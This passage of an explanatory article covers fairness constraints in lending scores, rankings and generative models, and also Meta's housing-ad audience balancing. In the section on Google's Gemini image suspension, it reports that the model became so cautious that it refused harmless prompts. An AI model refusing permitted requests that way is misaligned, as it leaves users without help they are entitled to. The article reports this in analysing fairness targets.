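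Refusing someone who scores 0.6 is right 40% of the time, while approving them would be right 60% of the time. Approving someone who scores 0.4 lowers the chance of a correct decision by the same amount. Over 30 people, this means 6 fewer correct decisions, so accuracy falls from 70% to 67%. Any common approval rate between 40% and 70% would lower accuracy equally, though it would change who gets the loans. The gap in true positive rates also reverses, since 34 of B's 46 repayers (74%) now get loans, compared with 41 of A's 60 (68%).

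Separate thresholds also imply that the same mistake costs more in one group than in the other. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, use a standard result for calibrated scores. If correct decisions cost nothing, the cheapest threshold is

$$t = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of approving someone who defaults and $c_{FN}$ the cost of refusing someone who would repay. A threshold of 0.6 makes sense if a default costs 1.5 times as much as a refused repayer, and a threshold of 0.4 if it costs two-thirds as much. The lender therefore treats a default in A as 2.25 times as serious as a default in B.

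Critics object that this holds the groups to different standards, based on a characteristic that should be irrelevant. As with changing training labels, whether this is justified depends largely on whether the records are biased. If an employer's past appraisals marked all women down by about the same amount, Weerts and colleagues argue, a lower threshold for women would restore a common standard. A lower threshold would not help with a disease that is harder to detect in one group because more people in that group have no symptoms. Equal treatment rates would mean treating more of them without evidence of who is ill.

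The lender's scores match its repayment records in both groups, so the lender could use the appraisal argument only if the records were biased. This can happen if, for example, clerks are more lenient about late payments by men.

### Equalized odds and ROC curves

Equalized odds is harder to reach with thresholds, because two rates have to match at once. Hardt and colleagues solve the problem with receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves. A group's ROC curve shows how its false and true positive rates rise together as the threshold falls. The lender's two curves run through these points:

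| Approve everyone scoring at least | A: false positive rate | A: true positive rate | B: false positive rate | B: true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The only points the groups share are those for approving everyone and approving nobody. But the lender can reach points between the rows by approving a random share of the applicants in a score band. If it approves a random half of A's 0.6 band, A's point is halfway along the straight line between its first two points. The lender can also reach points below a group's curve by making less accurate decisions than the scores allow. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the lender must choose one that lies on or below both curves.

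Let $a$ be the share of A's 0.6 band that gets loans and $b$ the share of B's 0.4 band, with everyone above those bands approved. The two rates match when

$$\frac{32+18a}{60} = \frac{28+12b}{46} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{8+12a}{40} = \frac{12+18b}{54}$$

The solution is $a = 8/9$ and $b = 11/15$. The curves cross there, at a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 7/15, or 0.47. They also cross at two other points, but this one gives the highest accuracy, 67.5%. About 67 people in A and 62 in B get loans.

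The method still works if a vendor supplies only yes/no decisions. A linear program then finds the best probability of granting a loan after a yes and after a no in each group. This lender would randomly refuse about 15% of A's approvals and approve about 26% of B's refusals, including some people who scored 0.2. Accuracy would fall to just under 65%, almost three points lower than with the scores.

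Equal opportunity is easier to satisfy because only the true positive rates have to match. If scores are finely spread, one ordinary threshold per group is enough. For this lender, the most accurate solution keeps B's 40 approvals and refuses about 22 more people in A, which lowers A's true positive rate to B's 61%. Accuracy is 67.8%, but nobody in B gains, an outcome called leveling down. Raising B's true positive rate to A's 83% instead would give an accuracy of 67.4%, which is less than one extra mistake in 200 decisions. A program that only maximises accuracy under the constraint would still choose to level down.

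Hardt and colleagues tested the criteria on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, belonging to Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. They assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers don't default, and calculated how much of the maximum profit it could make under each criterion.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
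| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one threshold for all groups, Black people who would not default found it much harder to qualify than others did, and under demographic parity the reverse was true. Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much profit as equal opportunity because the scores were less predictive for minority groups. Under equalized odds, the lender had to classify everyone as poorly as the group it predicted worst, and people in every group who would not default found it slightly harder to get a loan. The profit figures are calculated, and they count falling 90 days behind on any account as a default. At the common cutoff score of 620, the rate of such defaults was 18%, against about 2% for new loans, so the figures are a poor guide to what a real lender would lose.

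Hardt and colleagues see a benefit in making the lender bear the cost of poor predictions. Unlike applicants, the lender can improve its predictions, and the cost gives it a financial reason to collect better data on groups it predicts badly. Weerts and colleagues point out that moving thresholds doesn't make the scores any more informative for those groups. Until the lender invests in better predictions, it can equalise error rates only by making worse decisions about the people it predicts well. The two positions overlap, since Hardt and colleagues also recommend trying better features and more data before adjusting the scores.

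### Deciding by lot

Under the equalized odds rule, an applicant in group A who scores 0.6 has an 89% chance of getting a loan, and one in group B who scores 0.4 has a 73% chance. Chance decides the outcome for 60 of the 200 applicants, and about 11 of them don't get a loan. Fairlearn's guide to its algorithms, *Mitigation*, includes an implementation of the method by Hardt and colleagues, and the software lets users see the probabilities.

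Weerts and colleagues raise several objections. People expect a reason for an important decision, but an applicant who lost a draw can't get one based on her application. Lotteries and random mixtures of models also treat people inconsistently, because they can give identical applicants different answers. And it is harder to hold anyone responsible for a random result. These objections get stronger as the stakes rise, so a lottery that is tolerable for a small loan may not be for medical treatment.

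The best defence of a random draw is that the model has no information to separate people in the same band. Thirty people in group A score 0.6, and if only 27 of them can have loans, any choice based on the score alone is arbitrary. Choosing by order of application would be no less arbitrary than a draw, and easier to exploit.

This defence works only if the score captures what the lender could know. Weerts and colleagues note that scores can be badly calibrated or based on too few people from a group, in which case someone in the lottery may not be a borderline case. The method also doesn't limit the width of the band, so in the extreme, everyone in a group could face a random decision.

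If an applicant in B with a score of 0.4 could enter the lottery twice by reapplying, her chance of a loan would rise from 73% to 93%, and the groups' true and false positive rates would no longer match. To prevent this, the lender would have to record each applicant's draw and reuse it. With finely spread scores, demographic parity and equal opportunity need a lottery only to break ties. Equalized odds may still need one over a wide band of scores, because the groups' ROC curves may not cross at a useful point.

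### Matching whole distributions

Group thresholds equalise approval rates for one decision. A lender that also sets interest rates by score, or passes its scores to partners with their own cutoffs, might want the same share of each group to score above every possible cutoff. This stronger form of demographic parity requires each group to have the same distribution of scores. A common measure of the violation is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between groups in the share scoring above any single cutoff, which is 0.30 for the lender.

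Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, independently worked out the most accurate way to achieve it. First find the person's percentile within their own group. Then look up the score at that percentile in every group, and average those scores, weighted by group size. For two groups the new score is

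$$s^* = p_A\,Q_A(u) + p_B\,Q_B(u), \qquad u = F_g(s)$$

where $F_g(s)$ is the share of the person's group with a score of $s$ or less, $Q_A(u)$ is the score at percentile $u$ in A, and $p_A$ is A's share of the population. Suppose the 70th percentile is 0.62 in one group and 0.48 in the other, and the groups are equal in size. Both people at that percentile receive 0.55.

The method comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Here the cost of moving a score is the squared distance it travels. The squared Wasserstein distance between two groups is the average cost of moving each person in one group to the score at the same percentile in the other:

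$$W^2(A,B) = \int_0^1 \big(Q_A(u) - Q_B(u)\big)^2 \, du$$

The Wasserstein barycenter is the distribution with the smallest weighted average squared distance from the groups' score distributions. Any rule that satisfies parity has to give every group the same score distribution. Whichever distribution is used, the mean squared change in scores is smallest when people keep their rank within their group, and using the barycenter makes that change as small as possible. The new scores therefore have the lowest mean squared error of any scores that satisfy parity, provided the original scores were the best possible predictions and had no ties.

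Le Gouic and colleagues also derive the exact increase in mean squared error from parity, which is $p_A\,p_B\,W^2(A,B)$ for two groups. The lender's scores have ties, but the lender can break them at random.

| Rank within group, from the top | Score in A | Score in B | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Next 20% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Next 30% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Next 20% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
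| Last 10% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The scores differ by 0.2 over 70% of the ranks, so $W^2$ is 0.028 and the mean squared error rises by a quarter of that, from 0.200 to 0.207. The increase is small, but the new scores no longer match the probability of repayment. Among people with a new score of 0.5, 60% would repay in A and 40% in B. A loan officer who didn't know how the lender had adjusted the scores would misread them in both groups.

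When the groups differ in size, the smaller one moves further. Chzhen and colleagues use salaries as an example. Suppose the market salary at some rank is $60,000 for the 80% of workers in one group and $50,000 for the other 20%. The adjusted salary is $58,000 for both. The total payroll doesn't change, because for every four workers in the larger group who lose $2,000 each, one in the smaller group gains $8,000. They present $6,000 as the extra cost of fairness, but that is the increase for one worker from each group, which ignores the difference in group size.

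Setting up the map requires scores and group membership but no outcomes, so the lender can include people it refused. The procedure of Chzhen and colleagues splits each group's scores in half, then uses one half to find percentiles and the other to look up scores. It adds a tiny random amount to each score to break ties. On average, the largest remaining gap between two groups is at most

$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{N+1}}$$

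where $N$ is the number of people in the smaller group. The bound holds for any model, however bad. It is also loose, guaranteeing a gap below 0.19 with 1,000 people and below 0.05 only with about 14,400.

In tests with random forests on five datasets, the largest gap, which had ranged from 0.10 to 0.55, fell to 0.08 or less, while mean squared error rose by 14% to 65%. Chzhen and colleagues stress that the relative gain in fairness exceeds the relative loss of accuracy. This comparison means little, because the two percentages measure changes in different quantities.

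### Parity only where decisions happen

Much of this movement may be unnecessary. If the lender uses a single threshold of 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.2 gets the same decision as one who scores 0.3. In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) require parity only at chosen cutoffs or percentiles. They point out that pay-reporting rules in the EU and UK require medians and quartiles, and that lending audits commonly compare approval rates at the cutoffs lenders use.

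With one cutoff $z$, the method replaces each score $s$ in group $g$ with the value $y$ that minimises

$$p_g\,(y - s)^2 + \lambda_g\,\mathbb{1}[y \le z]$$

The first term is a penalty for moving the score. The second is a penalty for ending up at or below the cutoff, which is positive in a group that needs more approvals and negative in a group that needs fewer. For the lender, when the second penalty is 0.005 in B, lifting a score of 0.4 to just above 0.5 gives the same total as leaving it alone. Lifting a score of 0.2 would add a penalty of 0.045 to avoid one of 0.005, so scores of 0.2 stay where they are. In A, where the second penalty is −0.005, the total is the same whether a score of 0.6 stays there or drops to 0.5.

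The lender wants an approval rate of 55% in both groups, so it moves 15 people in each. The mean squared error rises by 0.0015, about a fifth of the increase from matching the whole distribution. But the gaps at other thresholds remain. If the lender later raised its threshold to 0.7, 40% of A and 20% of B would qualify, as before the adjustment.

Charpentier and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on crime rates in 1,994 US communities, grouped by their share of Black residents. Using a few cutoffs narrowed the gaps around them and typically moved the predictions less than full matching, which made the distributions overlap almost completely. This is expected because a rule with fewer conditions never needs to move scores further. Forcing one group to match the other's quartiles could increase the error when those quartiles were far from the group's own scores.

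Their theoretical guarantee is less useful at this scale. The method rounds scores to a grid of $K$ values, and the bound on the remaining gap grows with $K^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of cases used to set the charges. The simulations used 201 grid values and 4,000 cases in total, so $K^2/N$ is above 10. Since a gap can't exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing here unless its unspecified constant is very small. Their recommended choice, $K = N^{1/3}$, would give about 16 values.

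Charpentier and colleagues warn that whoever picks the cutoffs can leave disparities elsewhere in the distribution or use the method to comply only superficially. They also warn that small changes near a cutoff can alter rankings and create odd incentives. They recommend publishing the cutoffs and testing how the results change with different ones.

### Several criteria at once

An operator may instead want more criteria at a single cutoff. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, build on the ROC approach. They describe each group by its false and true positive rates and write every criterion as a condition on those two numbers. For a group with base rate $p$,

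$$\text{PPV} = \frac{p\,\text{TPR}}{p\,\text{TPR} + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}}$$

The approval rate is a weighted sum of the two numbers, so a linear program can handle it directly. The positive predictive value is a ratio, so the method tries a series of possible common values. For a common value of 0.70 with a tolerance of 0.05, each group's value has to be between 0.675 and 0.725, which is also a linear condition. After finding the best rates, the method sets thresholds that come close to them and makes up the difference by replacing some decisions with random ones.

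The lender can keep all four gaps (in approval rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and PPV) within 0.05. It would then approve about 42 people in A and 37 in B, with an accuracy of about 65%. Of the 42 approved in A, 31 or 32 would repay, compared with 33 if the lender approved the 42 with the highest scores. The lender has to turn down some of A's stronger applicants in favour of weaker ones to keep repayment rates among approved applicants close across the two groups.

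Jiang and Dobriban tested the method on COMPAS data and on ACSIncome, a newer census dataset for predicting income, where they compared five groups. They limited every gap to 0.05.

| | Accuracy | Approval rate gap | True positive rate gap | False positive rate gap | PPV gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, unadjusted | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| COMPAS, adjusted | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
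| ACSIncome, unadjusted | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| ACSIncome, adjusted | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

An adjustment fitted to the test data reached accuracies of 0.62 and 0.69, so most of the lost accuracy is due to the criteria and very little to the method. The PPV gap still averaged 0.07. Jiang and Dobriban count this as meeting the limit because it is within two standard deviations, but the unadjusted COMPAS model also meets that standard. The method's benefit on COMPAS was that the gap did not grow, whereas it rose to 0.15 under a competing method that targeted only demographic parity.

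They also report that the method changed few decisions, about 6% on COMPAS and 3% on ACSIncome. They count these changes from an intermediate rule whose thresholds the method has already moved, not from the original model's decisions, because changing 3% of the original decisions can't lower accuracy by ten points.

Fairness criteria left unconstrained can get much worse. In a second test on ACSIncome, Jiang and Dobriban limited the gaps in true positive rate, PPV and false omission rate (the share of refused people who would have turned out positive) to 0.10. Accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.57, the approval rate gap doubled from 0.24 to 0.48, and the false positive rate gap rose from 0.09 to 0.57.

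### Group membership and enough data

All of these adjustments require the lender to know each person's group when it makes a decision. Otherwise, it can't choose the right threshold or find the person's percentile. A model trained under a constraint can make decisions without this information. Charpentier and colleagues note that collecting and storing such data raises privacy concerns and that regulation may restrict it.

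The methods based on ROC curves also require outcomes for each group, and a lender has none for the people it refused. Small groups make the estimated rates imprecise. With 46 repayers in group B, an estimated true positive rate of 0.80 has a standard error of 6 points, so a rule that equalises the rates in this sample could easily leave a gap of that size between the groups' rates among new applicants.

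If the lender doesn't know applicants' groups, it may guess them, for example from names and addresses. Suppose it guesses wrong for 20% of the people in each group, whatever their score, and then sets thresholds so that 55% of each guessed group get loans. An audit that relies on the same guesses will find no gap. But the approval rates in the real groups are 63.6% in A and 46.4% in B, so about 17 points of the original 30-point gap remain. Real guesses are unlikely to be wrong at random, which could make the remaining gap larger or smaller.

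The lender could also ask applicants for their group and let them decline to answer. If 30% of each group declined, and the lender applied its ordinary threshold of 0.5 to them, 9 points of the gap would remain. Applicants who knew the rule could choose whether to answer based on which option helped them. Under demographic parity, someone in A with a score of 0.6 has a 50% chance of a loan if she states her group and is certain of one if she doesn't. Someone in B with a score of 0.4 can get a loan only if he states his. If everyone acted on this, A's approval rate would go back up to 70% while B's stayed at 55%.

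## Target proportions in image labels, search rankings and generated content

Some systems produce a set of outputs, such as labels for thousands of photographs, a page of job candidates or a batch of generated portraits. A fairness constraint can govern each group's share of the set, but it needs a target distribution, meaning the shares the set ought to have. Developers have taken those shares from the training data, the pool of candidates or the population, or have made them equal.

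### Image labels that match the training data

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied models that label the activity in a photograph and who is doing it. Women were 67% of the cooks in the training images, but the trained model labelled the cook as a woman in 84% of the pictures it identified as cooking. They call this increase bias amplification. It can arise because the model picks the more probable label for each picture. Whenever it can't make out the cook, it guesses "woman", because most cooks in the training images were women.

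For an activity $o$ and a gender $g$, let $c(o,g)$ be the number of pictures that carry both labels. The bias score is

$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

Write $b^*$ for the score in the training data and $\tilde{b}$ for the score in the model's predictions. Mean amplification is the average increase, measured for each activity in the direction the training data already leaned:

$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{g}\;\sum_{o:\; b^*(o,g) > 1/|G|} \big(\tilde{b}(o,g) - b^*(o,g)\big)$$

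Here $|O|$ is the number of activities and $|G|$ the number of genders, two in this study. Cooking contributes 0.84 − 0.67, or 0.17.

The constraint keeps the predicted share of men in each activity within 0.05 of the training share. If $M$ and $W$ count the pictures of that activity labelled with a man and a woman,

$$b^* - 0.05 \;\le\; \frac{M}{M+W} \;\le\; b^* + 0.05$$

For cooking, at least 28% of the cooks must be men, which rearranges to $0.28W - 0.72M \le 0$. The ratio depends on every picture in the set, so an exact solution would have to label them all jointly. Lagrangian relaxation avoids this by attaching a multiplier $\lambda$ to the constraint. The score of "woman cooking" falls by $0.28\lambda$ and that of "man cooking" rises by $0.72\lambda$, so the comparison between them shifts by $\lambda$. The model then labels each picture separately, as before, and the algorithm updates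 the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + 0.1\,(0.28W - 0.72M)\big)$$

Suppose the model finds 84 women and 16 men in 100 cooking pictures. The inner bracket is 12, so $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1.2. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so the label changes to "man" wherever the model had rated "woman" less than $e^{1.2}$, or 3.3, times as probable. If that changes 9 labels, the bracket drops to 3 and $\lambda$ rises to 1.5, which changes a few more. The constraint holds after 12 changes, and the pictures the model was surest about keep their labels. (An activity label can change too, because "man cooking" now also scores higher against "man washing".)

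| Test set | Mean amplification | Accuracy measure | Labels outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 activities | 0.042 → 0.025 | 24.1% → 24.0% | 149 → 102 |
| 66 objects | 0.040 → 0.021 | 45.4% → 45.4% | 38 → 16 |

Amplification fell by 40% to 48% with almost no loss of accuracy, which would make sense if the changes fall mainly on pictures the model was unsure about. But the algorithm stops after 100 rounds whether or not the constraints are met, and predictions for nearly half of the activities still violated them. In the cooking example, the share of men rose only from 16% to 20%.

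The target came from the training data. Labels for a photograph can be correct or incorrect, so using the training proportions is reasonable if new pictures resemble the training pictures. If someone ran the method on pictures from a men's cooking school, it would relabel men as women until no more than 38% of the cooks were labelled as men. The target also preserves any imbalance in the training data, where one gender made up at least 70% of the people in 47% of the activities. Newer neural networks have replaced these labelling models, and much of the work on amplification now concerns systems that generate text and images.

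### Search results that match the candidate pool

A recruiter may read only the first page of results, so a list with the right overall proportions can still put every woman near the bottom. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, therefore applied LinkedIn's target to every top-$k$ list, meaning the first $k$ results for each value of $k$. If a group's target share is $p$, its count among the first $k$ results must satisfy

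$$\lfloor p\,k \rfloor \;\le\; \text{count}_k \;\le\; \lceil p\,k \rceil$$

where the brackets round down on the left and up on the right. The algorithm fills the list from the top. If a group would otherwise fall below its minimum, the next place goes to that group's best remaining candidate. If not, it goes to the best remaining candidate from any group still under its maximum.

Suppose 40% of the candidates who match a search are women.

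| Position $k$ | Minimum women in top $k$ | Ranked by score | Women so far | Re-ranked | Women so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Man, 0.95 | 0 | Man, 0.95 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | Man, 0.93 | 0 | Man, 0.93 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | Man, 0.91 | 0 | Woman, 0.89 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | Man, 0.90 | 0 | Man, 0.91 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | Woman, 0.89 | 1 | Woman, 0.85 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | Man, 0.88 | 1 | Man, 0.90 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | Man, 0.86 | 1 | Man, 0.88 | 2 |
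| 8 | 3 | Woman, 0.85 | 2 | Woman, 0.80 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | Man, 0.84 | 2 | Man, 0.86 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | Man, 0.82 | 2 | Woman, 0.78 | 4 |

Ranking by score breaks the rule from the third position on. Re-ranking replaces the men at 0.84 and 0.82 with women at 0.80 and 0.78, and the average score of the top ten falls from 0.883 to 0.875. With four or more groups this algorithm can fail, because several groups may need the same position to meet their minimums. Geyik and colleagues also designed a version that can revise earlier positions and always meets the minimums, but LinkedIn used the simpler one because it was balancing only gender.

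LinkedIn tested the system for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom saw re-ranked results. The share of searches that met the minimum-count rule rose from 33% to 95%. There was no statistically significant change in the number of messages recruiters sent or the number candidates accepted, and LinkedIn extended the system to all users of its Recruiter product. This is good evidence that re-ranking didn't put recruiters off, but weaker evidence of how it affected candidates, because the reported totals don't show whether women received more messages or more jobs.

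The target was the share of men and women in the pool of candidates who met the recruiter's search criteria. Geyik and colleagues treat those candidates as qualified, so equal shares of qualified men and women reach the top results, which roughly matches equal opportunity. If the criteria screen out women, for instance by requiring an unbroken career, women's share of the pool falls and so does their target. If women make up 10% of the pool, the rule doesn't require any women in the first nine places. Meta's system for balancing who sees housing ads also bases its target on the people eligible to see the ad.

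### Language models

A model asked to invent a person has no candidate pool to match and no photograph to get right, so the developer has to bring in a target from outside. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, worked with GPT-2, an early language model, which they had trained further on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it wrote were about women, and they chose a target of 50%. They looked for the distribution of texts $p$ that meets the target while staying as close as possible to the original model $a$:

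$$\min_p \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\phi(x)] = 0.5$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is 1 if text $x$ is about a woman and 0 otherwise, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The solution has a simple form:

$$p(x) \propto a(x)\,e^{\lambda \phi(x)}$$

To raise the share of biographies about women from 7.4% to 50%, $e^\lambda$ must be 0.926/0.074, or about 12.5. Each biography of a woman becomes 12.5 times as likely relative to biographies of men. The odds between any two biographies of women stay the same, so the original model's fluency and variety are kept.

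The formula describes an ideal model but gives no direct way to generate text from it. Khalifa and colleagues therefore trained another model to imitate it, giving more weight to sample texts that the ideal model would produce more often. Roughly 36% of the new model's biographies were about women, well short of half. When they asked for only scientists, half of them women, about 75% of the biographies were about scientists and 29% were about women.

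In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) put the random choice into a single step by adding a "steering token" to the vocabulary for each group. The model draws one of these tokens, then writes an answer to fit it. One part of the training loss pushes the tokens' probabilities toward the target, and another trains the model to follow the token it has drawn. The table gives the average difference between actual and target shares when Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, is asked to name a person's attribute for a given occupation.

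| Method | Average over six targets | Gender in US jobs, equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.267 | 0.306 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 0.311 | 0.409 |
| Fine-tuning on examples in the target proportions | 0.135 | 0.051 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Steering tokens | 0.085 | 0.061 |

Direct preference optimisation, a common way of training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, did worst. Steering tokens did best on average, with little effect on general benchmarks, but they failed on the more realistic task of writing a story about someone's working day. With equal shares as the target, the gender error in the US stories was 0.38 both before and after training. An error of 0.5 means that all the answers for an occupation had the same gender. Steering tokens also require access to the model's weights, which customers of a closed model don't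 have.

Stating the target in the prompt fails because each request is separate, so the model would have to make a fresh random choice every time. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports a test in which five models each described 1,000 people, with instructions to make 49.5% of them male. Four of the models produced between 0% and 3% men, and only DeepSeek came close, at 52%.

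### Image generators

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, retrained part of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator. Their method generates a batch of portraits, and a classifier estimates each person's gender or race. If a batch of ten has eight men and the target is equal shares, the method selects about three men to change to women, choosing those whose faces would need the least change. The full version averages this selection over random draws from the target. A penalty keeps each new image close to the one the original model made from the same random noise.

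The researchers tested 50 occupations that they had left out of training. The average gap between the shares of men and women fell from 0.67 to 0.16, and the average gap between four racial groups fell from 0.42 to 0.09. The images matched their prompts as well as before. However, balancing gender and race lowered the share of older people from 20% to 15%. Adding a 25% target for older people raised their share to 24.8%. Retraining the network that generates the image, instead of the part that processes the prompt, produced some faces that the classifier counted as one gender and people would see as the other. An audit with a similar classifier could miss this.

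In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) control the proportions through prompts, without changing the image generator. The user sets target proportions, a language model rewrites a prompt such as "a doctor" into one prompt per group, and the system divides the images among those prompts accordingly. With equal shares for three groups and 50 images, each prompt gets about 17. On their main model, an index of how far skin-tone shares deviate from equal fell from 0.129 to 0.030. For high-status jobs, the share of dark-skinned people rose from under 2% to 30%.

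Two competing methods overshot the target. One of them, EntiGen, produced 77% to 93% dark-skinned people when the target was a third. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions in the training data mention dark skin more often than light skin, so a prompt for dark skin has a strong effect and a prompt for light skin has almost none. Their own measurements are also limited, because the prompts for occupations name racial groups while the evaluation measures skin tone, and equal shares of racial groups don't imply equal shares of skin tones.

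Several recent methods steer the model during image generation, without retraining it. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) adjusts the numerical form of the prompt at each step and mainly targets equal shares. *Debias Anything* (2026) steers a whole batch toward chosen proportions using pairs of text prompts, so the developer needs no images labelled by group. *FairImagen* (2025), which instead edits the prompt's numerical form before generation, reports a moderate loss of image quality and fidelity to the prompt. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the mix of groups can shift with the guidance scale, a setting for how closely the image follows the prompt, so an audit at one setting doesn't cover the others.

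### Google's suspension of images of people

In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people, three weeks after launching it. Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini had produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that it apparently refused to depict white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) described the criticism that followed, including from Elon Musk.

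In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), writing for Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless prompts.

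Raghavan gives no numerical target, and a different number wouldn't have solved the problem. A range of ethnicities suits a request for football players, but a request for German soldiers in 1943 already limits who could appear. The system needed a rule for when to apply the target, and such a rule is still easy to get wrong. Nizam and Davis's system defaults to equal shares of six skin types when its language model finds no reliable statistics for a prompt. That is sensible for "a smiling person", but a request for a Viking could trigger the same default, though the user can override it.

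*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested two later commercial systems, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, with prompts that didn't specify who should appear. Both overwhelmingly produced white, light-skinned people, although they differed sharply on gender. The episode therefore doesn't mean that generators now show too much variety.

### Which target to use

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked six models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, to invent a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Possible targets include women's share of actual US chief executives (33.0%), their share of the population (49.8%) and an equal split (50%). These models exceed all three, so the choice of target changes only the size of the measured error. A model that produced 45% women would have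 too many by the first target and too few by the other two.

It also shows that models no longer always exaggerate existing imbalances. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, an unadjusted model did exaggerate the imbalance among US software developers, making only 8% of them women when the real figure is 21%.

Zheng and colleagues argue that when a prompt asks for an invented person in a named place, the target should be that place's population. Workforce shares partly reflect barriers to training, hiring and promotion, so they shouldn't set the standard for fiction even when they are accurate. They accept workforce shares for a simulation of the actual labour market. Someone illustrating an article about today's boardrooms could make a similar case for 33%.

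Equal shares depend on how the developer defines the groups, so they are less neutral than they look. With three groups, each gets a third. If the developer splits one group in two, each half gets a quarter, and their combined share rises from a third to a half even though the population is the same. Equal shares also give each member of a small group more weight than each member of a large one. If one group is 90% of the population and another is 10%, a member of the smaller group gets nine times the weight of a member of the larger group.

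Zheng and colleagues measured how much the choice of target matters by comparing the six models' outputs with population shares and then with equal shares. The 51,840 outputs covered 12 places and six roles. Differences in race, religion and sexual orientation were scored from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The models' average scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.61 against population shares. Switching to equal shares raised or lowered the score of a typical comparison by 0.28 to 0.36. The prompts behind these scores required the models to state each attribute, so the results don't show what the models would write without being asked for those attributes.

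A developer can use the same tools to meet any of these targets, including one meant to exclude people. *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (2026), for example, steers a portrait generator to produce equal numbers of men and women in one test and 75% women in another.

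## Meta's system for balancing who sees housing ads

In June 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, settled a US government lawsuit over housing ads by agreeing to build a system that keeps each ad's audience close to a target distribution. Meta launched the system, called the Variance Reduction System (VRS), in January 2023. The VRS is probably the best documented large deployment of a fairness constraint, because the settlement led to numerical targets and regular reports by an outside reviewer.

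### The lawsuit and the auction

The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in housing, including housing ads, on grounds such as race, sex and disability. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists three practices the government challenged. Meta let advertisers include or exclude people by protected characteristics. It offered a tool for finding users who resembled an advertiser's existing audience. Its own algorithms then decided who in the targeted audience saw an ad.

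According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms* (2025), Meta stopped using the lookalike tool for housing ads and paid a $115,054 penalty, the largest the act then allowed. It built the VRS to address the third complaint. Meta denied any wrongdoing, as noted in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance.

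The third complaint matters most here because an advertiser can target men and women alike and still reach mostly men or mostly women. Imana, Shen and colleagues credit Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues with the first clear demonstration of this, in 2019 (*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, 2025). The 2019 team ran pairs of ads with the same targeting and found that the audiences still differed by gender and race, which suggested that the platform's algorithms were responsible.

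The skew can arise in the auction that Meta runs each time it has a chance to show someone an ad. The ads compete on

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

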